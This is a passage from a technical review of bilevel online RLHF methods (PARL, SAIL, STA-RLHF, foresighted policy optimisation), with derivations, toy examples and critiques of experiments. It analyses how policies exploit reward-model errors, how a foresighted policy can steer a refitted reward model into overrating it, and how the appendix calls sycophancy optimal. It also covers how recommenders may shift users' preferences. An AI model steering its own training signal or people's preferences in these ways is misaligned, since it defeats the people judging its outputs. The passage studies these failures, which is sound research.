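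## Making the policy account for its effect on the next reward model

PARL, PBRL and SAIL all minimise the reward model's prediction loss, with the policy as the follower. *STA-RLHF*, a workshop paper by Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues (2024), reverses the roles. The policy is the leader, and it is trained to maximise its reward under the reward model that would be fitted to its own responses. "STA" stands for "Stackelberg aligned", after the Stackelberg game, which has a leader and a follower.

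Gauthier and colleagues credit *STA-RLHF* with introducing this ordering and a nested gradient algorithm for it, but say that it did not analytically derive the terms of the policy's gradient under this ordering. Nesting means updating the follower several times for each leader step, so that the follower stays close to its best response. In their later work on BLPO, Prakash and colleagues, who include four of the five people who wrote *STA-RLHF*, treat nesting and the hypergradient as two separate changes to the standard algorithm. In RLHF, nesting removes staleness but omits the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues derive this term and build a training method on it.

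### The total policy gradient

The derivation is simplest if labellers rate each response with its true reward $U(x,y)$ instead of comparing two responses. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. Refitting on the policy's responses gives

$$\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi),\qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]+\Omega(\phi),$$

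where $\ell=\tfrac12(r_\phi-U)^2$ is the error on one response and $\Omega$ is a regulariser such as weight decay. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the usual policy objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty. Ordinary online RLHF follows the gradient of $J$ with $\phi$ held fixed. The leader's objective is $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\bar g}_{\text{steering term}},\qquad \bar g=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

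The vector $\bar g$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\phi$. It measures how the policy's mean score changes with each reward parameter. The KL penalty does not depend on $\phi$, so it contributes nothing to $\bar g$.

Implicit differentiation supplies the other factor, as it did for PARL, except that the Hessian now belongs to the reward model's loss:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{I}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big],\qquad \mathcal{I}(x,y)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y;\phi^*).$$

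$\mathcal{I}$ is an influence function, a tool from robust statistics. It gives the direction and rate at which the fitted parameters move if response $y$ becomes slightly more common in the training data. The factor $-\nabla_\phi\ell$ is the direction of one training step on that response. The inverse Hessian converts this step into a shift of the loss's minimum, and the shift is larger in directions where the loss is flatter.

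Putting the pieces together, the total gradient is an ordinary policy gradient, KL penalty included, for a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;\mathcal{I}(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

The added term estimates how the policy's mean score after the next reward model refit would change if the policy gave a given response more often. An overrated response usually receives a penalty, because labelling it will lower its score and the scores of similar responses. But it can receive a bonus if correcting its score raises the scores of the responses the policy writes most often.

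### When the steering term vanishes

For squared error, $\nabla_\phi\ell=(r_\phi-U)\nabla_\phi r_\phi$. If the reward model matches the true reward at every response, this gradient is zero everywhere, and so are the influence function and the steering term. However, the weight decay regulariser pulls the parameters slightly away from an exact fit, which leaves a small error and therefore a small steering term.

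In PARL, the leader can improve its objective with easily predicted pairs even when the reward model is perfect. Such pairs don't help when the policy is the leader, because its objective contains only scores.

With pairwise labels, Gauthier and colleagues draw the response $y$ from the policy and a second response $y'$ from a fixed reference policy. Write $m=r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')$ for the score gap, $P_\phi=\sigma(m)$ for the predicted probability that $y$ wins, and $P^*$ for the true one. Then

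$$\nabla_\phi\ell_{\mathrm{BT}}=\delta\,\nabla_\phi m,\qquad \delta=P_\phi-P^*.$$

Here $\delta$ is the reward model's overconfidence in $y$. The rest of the derivation is the same, except that the influence function is averaged over $y'$. The steering term is zero if every predicted probability is correct. If both responses come from the policy, there is a second steering term of the same kind.

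Comparisons, unlike ratings, leave the zero point of the score undetermined. This is harmless in ordinary training, but the choice of zero point changes $\bar g$. At the stable point of the three-length example, the ordinary policy gradient is zero, and raising the policy's parameter $\theta$ by 0.1 makes answers longer and lowers the refitted $w$ by about 0.064. When the score is $w$ times the length, $\bar g$ is the mean length, 1.73, and the steering term is −1.11. If the team instead sets the reference policy's mean score to zero, $\bar g$ is only 0.31, and the steering term is −0.20. Both versions fit the labels equally well, so a team that uses the exact steering term has to fix the zero point in the same way at every refit, for example with the normalisation that Ziegler and colleagues used.

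### What "alignment collapse" means

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of the ordinary loop. The policy exploits errors in the reward model and produces low-quality responses that receive high rewards, and the feedback on these responses sustains the exploitation. Unlike overoptimisation, which can happen against a frozen reward model, alignment collapse requires a reward model that learns from the policy's responses. Gauthier and colleagues note that Springer and colleagues, also in 2026, used the same term for a loss of safety during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no such loop.

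According to the abstract, the feedback reinforces the errors. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because a training step on a correctly labelled, overrated response lowers its score. An appendix gives a more convincing explanation. By the time the reward model has corrected one error, the policy has moved to responses on which the reward model is again unreliable, and this repeats. The swings between long and short answers in the three-length loop are an example.

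A proof for a linear reward model shows another way that training can get stuck. Let a response be a vector $y$ with score $w\cdot y$ and a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2$ in place of the KL penalty. In each round, the policy moves to its exact optimum, $w/\beta$, and the reward model takes one gradient step on that response alone. The step is a multiple of $y$, which is itself a multiple of $w$, so the update can change the length of $w$ but can't turn it, and training never corrects an error in the initial direction. Under conditions that include a small learning rate, the policy moves outwards along the line through $w$ and settles beyond the best point on that line.

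The proof only holds if the policy produces a single response and the reward model discards all earlier ones. A more varied policy or retained old data would supply the missing directions. The proof therefore describes an extreme case of lost diversity and doesn't show that a typical online RLHF run must behave this way.

### Three forms of foresighted policy optimisation

Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds the steering correction, scaled by a coefficient $\gamma$, to the policy's reward. It follows the total gradient when $\gamma=1$ and the exact correction is treated as a fixed reward at each step. Computing the exact correction requires an inverse Hessian and the true preferences, so Gauthier and colleagues propose two forms that are easier to compute.

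| Form | Correction with ratings | Correction with comparisons | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\langle\bar g,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle$ | $\langle\bar g,\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{BT}}(x,y,y')\rangle$ | Inverse Hessian, true preferences |
| Relaxed | $-(r_\phi-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$ | $-\delta\,\langle\nabla_\phi r_\phi,\nabla_\phi m\rangle$ | True preferences |
| Lookahead | $r_{\phi_t}-r_{\phi_{t-1}}$ | $-\hat\delta\,\langle\nabla_\phi r_\phi,\nabla_\phi m\rangle$ | The previous reward model |

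The relaxed form makes three approximations:

- it replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in all directions;
- it replaces $\bar g$, the average over the policy's responses, with the reward gradient at the response in question;
- it uses the current reward parameters instead of the refitted ones.

The remaining term measures a response's influence on its own score, which is the change that one training step on the response would make to that score, divided by the learning rate. This matches TracIn, an earlier method for estimating the influence of training examples. Of the three approximations, replacing $\bar g$ changes the meaning most, because the relaxed term no longer measures how a response would affect the scores of everything the policy writes.

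Gauthier and colleagues checked the approximation of the Hessian on a small neural reward model, at 81 points along one training run. The steering gradients computed with and without the inverse Hessian pointed in nearly the same direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.956 and 93% of the values above 0.9. However, the Hessian had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 points, the lowest being −10.2, so none of them was a minimum. The formula with the inverse Hessian describes how a minimum moves, so this agreement does not show that either formula predicts how the reward model would respond. The check also did not test the replacement of $\bar g$.

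The lookahead form tries to do without the true reward. A small gradient step on a response changes its score by roughly the learning rate times the relaxed correction, so the change in score between the last two reward models can stand in for the correction. For comparisons, the same reasoning gives an estimate of the overconfidence,

$$\hat\delta=-\frac{m_{\phi_t}-m_{\phi_{t-1}}}{\lVert\nabla_\phi m\rVert^2+\varepsilon},$$

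where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This adds a further approximation, because the latest update trained on other responses, and the estimate assumes that it moved the new response's score as a step on that response would have.

The lookahead form also assumes small updates. After a full refit, the change in score reflects an error that the refit has already corrected. In the three-length loop, the second refit moves $w$ from 0.66 to −1.59. With scores measured from a two-sentence answer, the score of a one-sentence answer rises from −0.66 to 1.59, and the lookahead form adds a bonus of $2.25\gamma$. But the one-sentence answer's true reward is 1 below that of the two-sentence answer, so the refitted model already badly overrates it, and the bonus would strengthen the collapse to short answers. Lookahead therefore suits a loop that updates the reward model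 a little at a time, not one that refits it completely between long rounds.

### A relaxed correction by hand

In the first simulation, a response is a list of 50 numbers. The true reward has a maximum of 10, reached when the first three numbers are 2 and the rest are 0, and it falls off quickly around that point. The reward model is linear, with initial weights near 1 for the first three numbers and near 0 for the others. It cannot represent the true reward because a linear function has no peak.

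Suppose the initial weights are exactly 1 and 0, and compare the best response, (2, 2, 2), with an overshooting one, (3, 3, 3), omitting the zero entries. The gradient of a linear score with respect to its weights is the response itself, so $\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$ is the sum of the response's squared entries. For the overshooting response, the proxy reward is 9, the true reward is 4.1 and the sum of squares is 27. The relaxed correction is $-(9-4.1)\times27$, or about −133. The simulation uses $\gamma=0.1$ and subtracts a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squares.

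| | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 6 | 9 |
| True reward | 10 | 4.1 |
| Relaxed correction | +48 | −133 |
| Cost | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Policy objective without the correction | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Policy objective with the correction | 9.6 | −7.0 |

Ordinary training prefers the overshooting response, and the correction reverses the order. It does so by a very direct route. With $k=\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$, the corrected reward is

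$$r_\phi+\gamma\tilde{\mathcal R}=(1-k)\,r_\phi+k\,U,$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ is the relaxed correction. This is a mixture of the proxy reward and the true reward. At (2, 2, 2), $k$ is 1.2, so the policy trains on 1.2 times the true reward minus 0.2 times the proxy. Any method that gives the policy this much of the true reward should find the peak, whether or not it has anything to do with foresight.

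The pairwise version has a different weakness, because the sign of its correction can depend on the reward's undetermined zero point. For example, the three-length reward model with $w=-1.59$ gives a one-sentence answer an 83% chance of beating a two-sentence reference answer. The true figure is 27%, so $\delta=0.56$. If the score is $w$ times the length, $\nabla_\phi r_\phi=1$ and $\nabla_\phi m=-1$. Their product is negative, so the overrated answer gets a bonus of 0.56. If length is instead measured from two sentences, the product is positive and the answer gets a penalty of 0.56. When the reward model is a linear function of features, the product cannot be negative if the two feature vectors have equal norm, so the problem may be rare in practice. Replacing $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ with $\nabla_\phi m$ would rule it out.

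### The two simulations

In the 50-dimensional simulation, the policy and the reward model each took one gradient step per round for 300 rounds, and the reward model trained only on the newest response. With ordinary training, the policy relied more and more on the 47 numbers that have no value to people, and the true reward dropped. With the relaxed correction, the policy ended close to the best response.

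The second simulation used 10 dimensions and a neural reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. The true reward again had a single peak of 10. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trained on the 50 most recent responses, five of them new. Ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away, while training with the correction converged to it. The result held across five random seeds.

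Both simulations used the relaxed form with the true reward supplied. They demonstrate the collapse of the ordinary loop well, because the true reward is known exactly. They are weak evidence for the remedy, because neither includes an obvious control, which is to give the policy the same mixture of proxy and true reward with a constant $k$ that contains no information about the reward model's gradients. They also don't test the lookahead form, which is the one a team without the true reward could use.

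### A larger reward model and a longer memory

The ablations on the neural simulation are more useful to someone running an online RLHF loop, because they change only the ordinary method. Each covers 4,000 rounds and five seeds.

Widening the two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, which raises the number of parameters from about 1,400 to 69,000, largely eliminated the collapse. This result is consistent with the theory, since a reward model that fits the true reward has almost no steering term. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that a better reward model has fewer errors to exploit.

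Keeping more data helped only when the reward model was trained on the full history. Gauthier and colleagues compared the full history with buffers of the latest 1, 50 and 500 responses, all with the small reward model. Increasing the buffer from 1 to 500 did not consistently prevent collapse, whereas the full history let the ordinary loop approach the peak. At five new responses per round, a buffer of 500 covers only the last 100 of 4,000 rounds. The policy's exploration noise also shrank by a factor of 100 during training, so late in the run the buffer holds nearly identical responses, while the full history retains the varied ones from the start. Pooling the data also did best in the four-round experiment of Wolf and colleagues.

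These results weaken the claim that omitting the steering term is the cause of collapse, because the ordinary loop omits it in every ablation and still does well in two of them. Both remedies may work by making the omitted term smaller, since a long history leaves each new response with less influence on the next fit. If so, a team can shrink the term without computing it. Gauthier and colleagues do not compare FPO with an ordinary loop that has a full history or a larger reward model, and FPO would have to beat that loop to justify its added complexity.

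### The test on Llama-3.2-1B

The language-model test starts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and trains low-rank adapters on it. The reward model is a pre-trained DeBERTa network, of which only the final layer, the head, keeps learning. A frozen copy of the same Llama model acts as the preference oracle. Each of 500 iterations uses one prompt from UltraFeedback and has four steps:

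1. The oracle writes a reference response, and the policy writes eight candidates of at most 32 tokens.
2. The training code selects the candidate with the highest score. Ordinary RLHF uses the reward model's score alone, while FPO adds the relaxed or lookahead correction.
3. The reward model's head trains on the oracle's preference between the selected candidate and the reference response.
4. The policy trains to make the selected candidate more likely.

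The relaxed form queries the oracle on all eight candidates before selecting one, while ordinary RLHF and the lookahead form query it only to label the selected candidate. With human labellers, the relaxed form would therefore need eight comparisons per prompt instead of one, and each would give only a noisy estimate of the true preference.

After training, each model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Qwen3.5-9B judged pairs of answers in random order, with no labels showing which model wrote each answer.

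| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of non-tied comparisons won | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | $1.5\times10^{-12}$ |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 0.029 |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | $8\times10^{-17}$ |

The lookahead result is the fair comparison, and it shows only a small advantage for FPO. The judge called 46% of the pairs ties, and the net advantage is 41 questions out of 817. A two-sided test, which does not assume that FPO can only help, gives a p-value of about 0.057. Both p-values account for uncertainty about the questions, but not for how the result would vary if the training were repeated. Each method had a single run with the same seed.

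The evidence that the lookahead estimate itself works under these conditions is stronger. After the first 40 iterations, its sign matched that of the true overconfidence for 93% of 3,649 candidates, and for over 99% of those with above-median errors. The correction changed which candidate the code selected in 224 of the 500 iterations, but the gain was still small. The relaxed form's much larger gain probably comes from the oracle's detailed information about the candidates, although the two forms also used different coefficients (10 and 350).

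The oracle makes even that larger gain hard to interpret. Its "true reward" for a response is 5 minus the average negative log-probability per token under the frozen Llama model. The odds that one response beats another are the ratio of their typical token probabilities, so a response with a typical token probability of 50% beats one with 25% two times in three. The oracle favours text that is predictable to the starting model. Predictability has no direct connection with truth, and TruthfulQA consists largely of questions whose predictable answer is false. Selecting with this oracle may mainly keep the policy close to its starting point.

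A comparison with the starting model would help to settle this, but all the reported comparisons are between trained models. The results also include no curve of proxy reward against the oracle's reward, so they do not show whether ordinary RLHF collapsed in this experiment.

The relaxed form may lead partly because its model answers more cautiously, since the judge was instructed to penalise confident false statements. On five of the ten sample questions that Gauthier and colleagues print, the relaxed model declines to answer or says it has no information. One of these asks for the missing word in a Gulf state's name ("the United what?"), which both other models supply correctly. The samples are not random, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model refuses, but counting refusals in all 817 answers would be easy. General ability did not measurably decline. All three models scored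 about 49% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and between 40% and 42% on 50 science questions.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is on the scale of a proof of concept. It took about ten hours, including the judging, and everything except the judging ran on a laptop. Because gradients were accumulated over four prompts, the 500 iterations updated each model 125 times. The 32-token responses are one or two sentences long, which leaves little room for exploits that develop over a longer answer, such as padding or repetition. The reward model's body was frozen, so it could not learn new features, and its errors and corrections do not resemble those of a fully refitted reward model.

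Because the experiment trained only the head, it could have computed the exact correction, with the oracle's preferences supplied, but it did not. With fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is that of a logistic regression, which is convex, and a squared penalty on the weights makes it strongly convex, as the derivation requires. The head of this DeBERTa model has 768 weights, so a laptop can invert the 768 × 768 Hessian in well under a second. Running the exact correction beside the relaxed form would separate the benefit of anticipating the next reward model from the benefit of seeing the oracle's preferences, since both would have the same access to the oracle.

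## Whether the bilevel objectives ask for the right thing

The experiments on PARL, SAIL and FPO do not show how well each method solves its own bilevel problem. But even a perfect solution could be a worse policy, because the objectives do not reward only good responses. When the reward model leads, they also reward labels that are easy to predict. When the policy leads, they also reward high scores from the next reward model, even if undeserved.

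### Easy labels lower the loss

Take one pair of responses. Let $p$ be the true probability that labellers prefer the first, and $\hat p$ the reward model's prediction. The expected Bradley–Terry loss on this pair splits into two parts:

$$-p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)\;=\;\underbrace{h(p)}_{\text{label entropy}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}_{\text{reward model's error}},\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

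The label entropy $h(p)$ measures how unpredictable the label is, even to someone who knows the true reward. It is 0.69 when labellers split evenly, 0.58 when they prefer one response 73% of the time, and 0.37 when they prefer it 88% of the time. The error is zero when the prediction is correct.

Ordinary refitting of the reward model holds the pairs fixed, so the average entropy of their labels is constant and the loss can fall only if the model's error does. In PARL and SAIL, the reward parameters also determine which pairs the policy generates. Training can therefore lower the upper-level loss by moving the policy towards pairs with predictable labels, even if the reward model's scores become less accurate.

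Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same problem outside RLHF. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard the second method as a form of cheating, because the system changes the task instead of solving it.

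### An example with two responses

The following example is invented for this report. Two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Labels are unlimited, and the reward model can represent any gap $g$ between the two scores. Each pair is two independent draws from the policy, so it may contain the same response twice. When it does, the label is a fair coin flip, with an entropy of 0.69 nats.

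The policy trained on a gap of $g$ writes the better response with probability $q=\sigma(g/\beta)$. A share $2q(1-q)$ of pairs then contains both responses, and the average loss is

$$L(g)=\log 2-2q(1-q)\big[\log 2-c(g)\big],$$

where $c(g)$ is the loss on a pair with both responses. Ordinary refitting minimises $c(g)$ and returns the true gap of 1 for any policy that still produces both responses. The bilevel method minimises all of $L(g)$.

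| β | Method | Score gap | Probability of the better response | Pairs with both responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refitting | 1.00 | 73% | 39% | 0.650 |
| 1 | Bilevel | 0.80 | 69% | 43% | 0.647 |
| 0.1 | Refitting | 1.00 | 99.995% | 0.009% | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | Bilevel | 0.15 | 81% | 31% | 0.684 |

The bilevel solution has a lower loss but a less accurate reward model. The reward model understates the gap between the better and worse responses, so the policy keeps sampling the worse one. This lowers the loss by replacing some pairs whose labels are random with pairs whose labels are easier to predict. At β = 0.1, the mean true reward minus the KL penalty, which the policy is supposed to maximise, falls from 0.93 to 0.79.

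The effect is consistent with Ding and colleagues' view that SAIL's sampling term encourages exploration. Here the term makes the policy more varied, but labels are unlimited and the reward model is already correct, so there is nothing left to learn from the extra variety.

### Three or more responses

Long responses are almost never identical, and a team could drop identical pairs anyway. Dropping them removes the bias when only two responses are possible, because every remaining pair compares the same two responses. With three or more, the policy still affects which comparisons are common.

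To see this, start from a reward model that matches the true reward and change the score $s_k$ of a single response $k$. The reward model's error is at its minimum for every pair, so a small change in the score has no first-order effect on it. What remains is the effect on the mix of pairs. Let $Q_k$ be the share of pairs that contain response $k$. With the closed form for the optimal policy, the slope of the loss is

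$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_k}=\frac{Q_k(1-Q_k)}{\beta}\,\Big(\bar h_{\text{with }k}-\bar h_{\text{without }k}\Big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average label entropy of the pairs with or without $k$. The true reward is a stationary point only if, for every response, these two averages are equal. With two responses, $Q_k=1$ and the slope is zero. With more, equality would be a coincidence.

For example, suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. Comparing A with C gives the most predictable label (entropy 0.37), while the other two comparisons each have an entropy of 0.58. At the correct scores, the slope of the leader's loss is −0.005 with respect to A's score, +0.040 for B's and −0.035 for C's. The leader's first step away from the correct scores therefore lowers B's score and raises that of C, the worst response, since the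 label is easier to predict when C is compared with A.

So the bias can favour bad responses as long as they contrast clearly with good ones.

### Limiting the bias

This problem barely affects SAIL as tested, because most of its data come from a fixed dataset and the sampling term has a small coefficient. If 70% of the pairs in the two-response example come from the reference policy and 30% from the current one, and the coefficient is 0.3, as in the best DPR setting, the gap at β = 1 is 0.98 instead of 0.80. At β = 0.1 it is 1.00 to two decimal places. But Ding and colleagues kept the mixing weight at or below 0.3 to limit training time, and found that DPR generally improved with larger weights. The small mixing weight and coefficient also reduce any benefit of the sampling term, and A-PARL has no such coefficient.

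A more direct remedy is to subtract the label entropy from the loss, so that only the reward model's error remains. One label per pair cannot separate the two, but two independent labels can if the team measures squared error. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be 1 if the respective labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_1-\hat p)(z_2-\hat p)\big]=(p-\hat p)^2,$$

so the product of the two errors estimates the squared error without any contribution from label noise. This doubles the labelling cost per pair.

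Without the entropy term, however, a pair of identical responses adds nothing to the loss, so a policy that has collapsed onto one response can make almost any reward model look accurate. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, a reward model that ranks the responses in the wrong order has an average squared error of only 0.00002, because its policy almost never produces both responses in a pair. A team would therefore have to drop identical pairs as well. Even then, if the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the leader can still gain by steering the policy towards pairs that the model happens to predict well.

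The bias might even help when labels are few. At β = 0.1, only about one pair in 11,000 from the ordinarily refitted policy contains both responses, so a batch of 1,000 labelled pairs would probably contain no useful ones. The same number of pairs from the bilevel policy would include about 305 useful ones. To benefit, the team would have to refit an ordinary reward model on those pairs and train the final policy against it, because the bilevel reward model understates the gap.

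*Self-Exploring Language Models* also observes that sampling from a reward-maximising model explores too little, so it proposes a bilevel objective deliberately biased towards responses that may have a high reward. Seeking such responses is a better target for exploration than seeking predictable labels, which led the leader to raise the score of the worst response in the three-response example.

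### When a foresighted policy corrects itself

When the policy is the leader, easy labels no longer help. The concern is that the policy can raise its future score either by writing better responses or by influencing what the next reward model learns.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the exact solution is "naturally self-correcting", because a foresighted policy avoids responses that the current reward model overrates. But the same paper notes that a response earns a bonus if generating it pushes the reward model towards overrating it. An appendix describes sycophancy, tailoring responses to what seems to please a user or score well with a reward model, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating its responses.

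Both descriptions can be right, depending on the kind of feedback. Suppose that labellers rate single responses, that the reward model can add a free constant to every score, and that it is fitted by least squares to the current policy's responses alone. The best constant makes the average error on those responses zero. The policy's mean score under the refitted model is then equal to its mean true reward, and the leader's objective becomes

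$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[U(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

This is exactly what the team wants to maximise, however inaccurate the reward model is on individual responses. The policy cannot gain by misleading a reward model if the average reward it predicts for the policy's responses is always correct. The self-correction claim then holds in full, provided that the labellers' ratings are correct. Both simulations by Gauthier and colleagues use ratings, so they are a favourable setting for foresight.

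The identity fails if the reward model also trains on old responses. More importantly for RLHF, it fails when the reward model trains on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the average score.

### Misleading the reward model with honest labels

In the three-length example with comparisons, again with β = 0.2, the policy now maximises its score under the reward model that will be refitted to its own pairs. The zero point of the score affects the result, so the table includes two choices of zero point.

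| Solution | $w$ | One sentence | Two | Three | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.36 |
| Stable point of ordinary refitting | 0.19 | 35% | 57% | 8% | 0.49 |
| Policy as leader, reference policy's mean score set to zero | 0.40 | 45% | 51% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Policy as leader, score equal to $w$ × length | 0.85 | 78% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.21 |

In the last row, the foresighted policy is worse than the team's starting policy. It writes mostly one-sentence answers, so nearly all informative comparisons are between one sentence and two, and labellers usually prefer the longer answer. The next reward model learns to reward length and raises every score. The mean proxy reward is 1.04, compared with 0.33 at the stable point.

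Every label in this example reflects what the labeller actually prefers. The reward model is wrong only because the policy determines which answers labellers see, and the policy rarely writes the three-sentence answers that would show that length can be bad.

Fixing the reference policy's mean score at zero removes most of this incentive, because a higher $w$ then raises only the scores of answers longer than average. Some of the incentive remains, so the reward model predicts that labellers prefer three sentences to two 60% of the time, compared with 55% at the stable point. The true figure is 12%. The policy writes fewer three-sentence answers, as the self-correction claim predicts, but it also writes fewer of the two-sentence answers that people like best.

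These results come from a reward model with a single parameter. A well-specified one would leave no room for this kind of steering.

### Short-sighted learners and hidden incentives

Gauthier and colleagues treat the short-sightedness of ordinary RLHF as the fault to repair, whereas Krueger and colleagues see it as a possible safeguard. Krueger and colleagues coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" and studied when learners pursue an incentive to cause it. The incentive is present if the shift would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, for instance because training optimises only for the current step. They asked whether changing the training algorithm could reveal the incentive even if the loss or reward stayed the same.

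In the first test, a learner predicts two random targets that both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes all the variance of the other at the next step. The learner fails the test if it makes a worse prediction now to make later predictions easier.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. The agent's training gives no weight to future rewards, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, the incentive is no longer hidden.

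Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this outer loop, learners often failed, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent. The outer loop selected learners that benefited from their own earlier influence, even though each learner's updates did not account for the future.

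Failures also occurred when replacement happened after every step, so looking further ahead was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so its current reward is higher and selection favours it. Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, could fail for a similar reason without any outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though its discount factor gave future rewards no weight.

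A third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed users' interests more. The user base often shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Among learners with more than 60% accuracy, population-based training caused a larger shift than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation, so the result shows that the training method can amplify it but not how often it happens in real recommenders.

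They also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. It reduced failures in the first two tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with short intervals, where cooperation reached up to 20%. It did not work well for the news recommender.

None of these experiments uses a reward model trained on preferences, but the selection effect could easily occur in online RLHF. If a team trains several policies and keeps the one that scores highest after refitting the reward model, it adds an outer loop that favours policies that cause the refitted reward model to overrate them. Choosing the run whose reward model is most accurate on its own policy's pairs also favours runs with easy pairs. It would be safer to choose using a shared set of comparisons with fresh human labels.

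Short-sightedness does not prevent drift, however. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally. The ordinary three-length loop, for example, swings between short and long answers although neither component has any incentive to cause the swings.

The disagreement is therefore about what the foresighted policy should optimise. Foresight helps if the refitted reward model is right on average about the policy's responses, as it is with ratings and a free constant. Even then, the case for foresight is weaker if the policy can influence the labellers as well as the reward model. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. The theory behind FPO assumes a fixed true reward, which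 excludes this possibility.

### What the relaxed correction leaves out

The relaxed form of FPO avoids much of the problem because, unlike the exact form, it counts only a response's effect on its own score.

A small invented example with ratings shows the difference. A policy writes formal responses 80% of the time and casual ones 20% of the time. The reward model has one parameter, $w$, and no constant term, and it scores formal responses as $w$ and casual ones as $-w$. The best fit to the ratings is $w=0.64$, which overrates both kinds of response.

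| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.40 | −1.60 |
| Reward model's score | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Score with the exact correction | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Score with the relaxed correction ($\gamma=1$) | 0.40 | −1.60 |

Casual responses are bad and overrated, but the exact correction gives them a bonus of 0.58. Each one gets a low rating, which raises $w$ and with it the scores of the far more common formal responses. The exact form therefore rewards the policy for writing bad responses that raise the scores of its other responses. The relaxed form leaves out that benefit and penalises casual responses for being overrated. It reproduces the true rewards exactly here because the squared reward gradient is 1 for both kinds and $\gamma=1$.

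With ratings, the relaxed correction always has the right sign, penalising overrated responses and favouring underrated ones. This is not guaranteed with comparisons, because they leave the score's zero point undetermined, which can reverse the sign.

Dropping the effects on other responses also leaves the relaxed form with no direct reward for exploration, because the policy no longer gets credit for a response whose label would improve the reward model's predictions for others. The relaxed form works more like a correction to the current reward model than a way to influence the next one, so its results cannot show whether a policy that fully anticipates its effect on the reward model would be safe.

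## What the convergence theorems guarantee

Several bilevel methods have a proof that training converges. How useful such a proof is depends on what training converges to and what the proof assumes.

### Where training can end up

As an invented example, take SAIL's objective $J$ on a prompt with two possible responses. The starting policy produces the better response 20% of the time, labellers prefer it to the other in 90% of comparisons, and β = 0.1. The two responses in a pair are drawn independently, so they may be identical, and then the label is random with equal odds. The policy has one parameter, θ, the log-odds of the better response.

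| Probability of the better response | $J$ | Slope of $J$ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | −0.700 | 0 | Global minimum |
| 20% | −0.693 | 0.013 | Starting policy |
| 70% | −0.658 | 0 | Global maximum |
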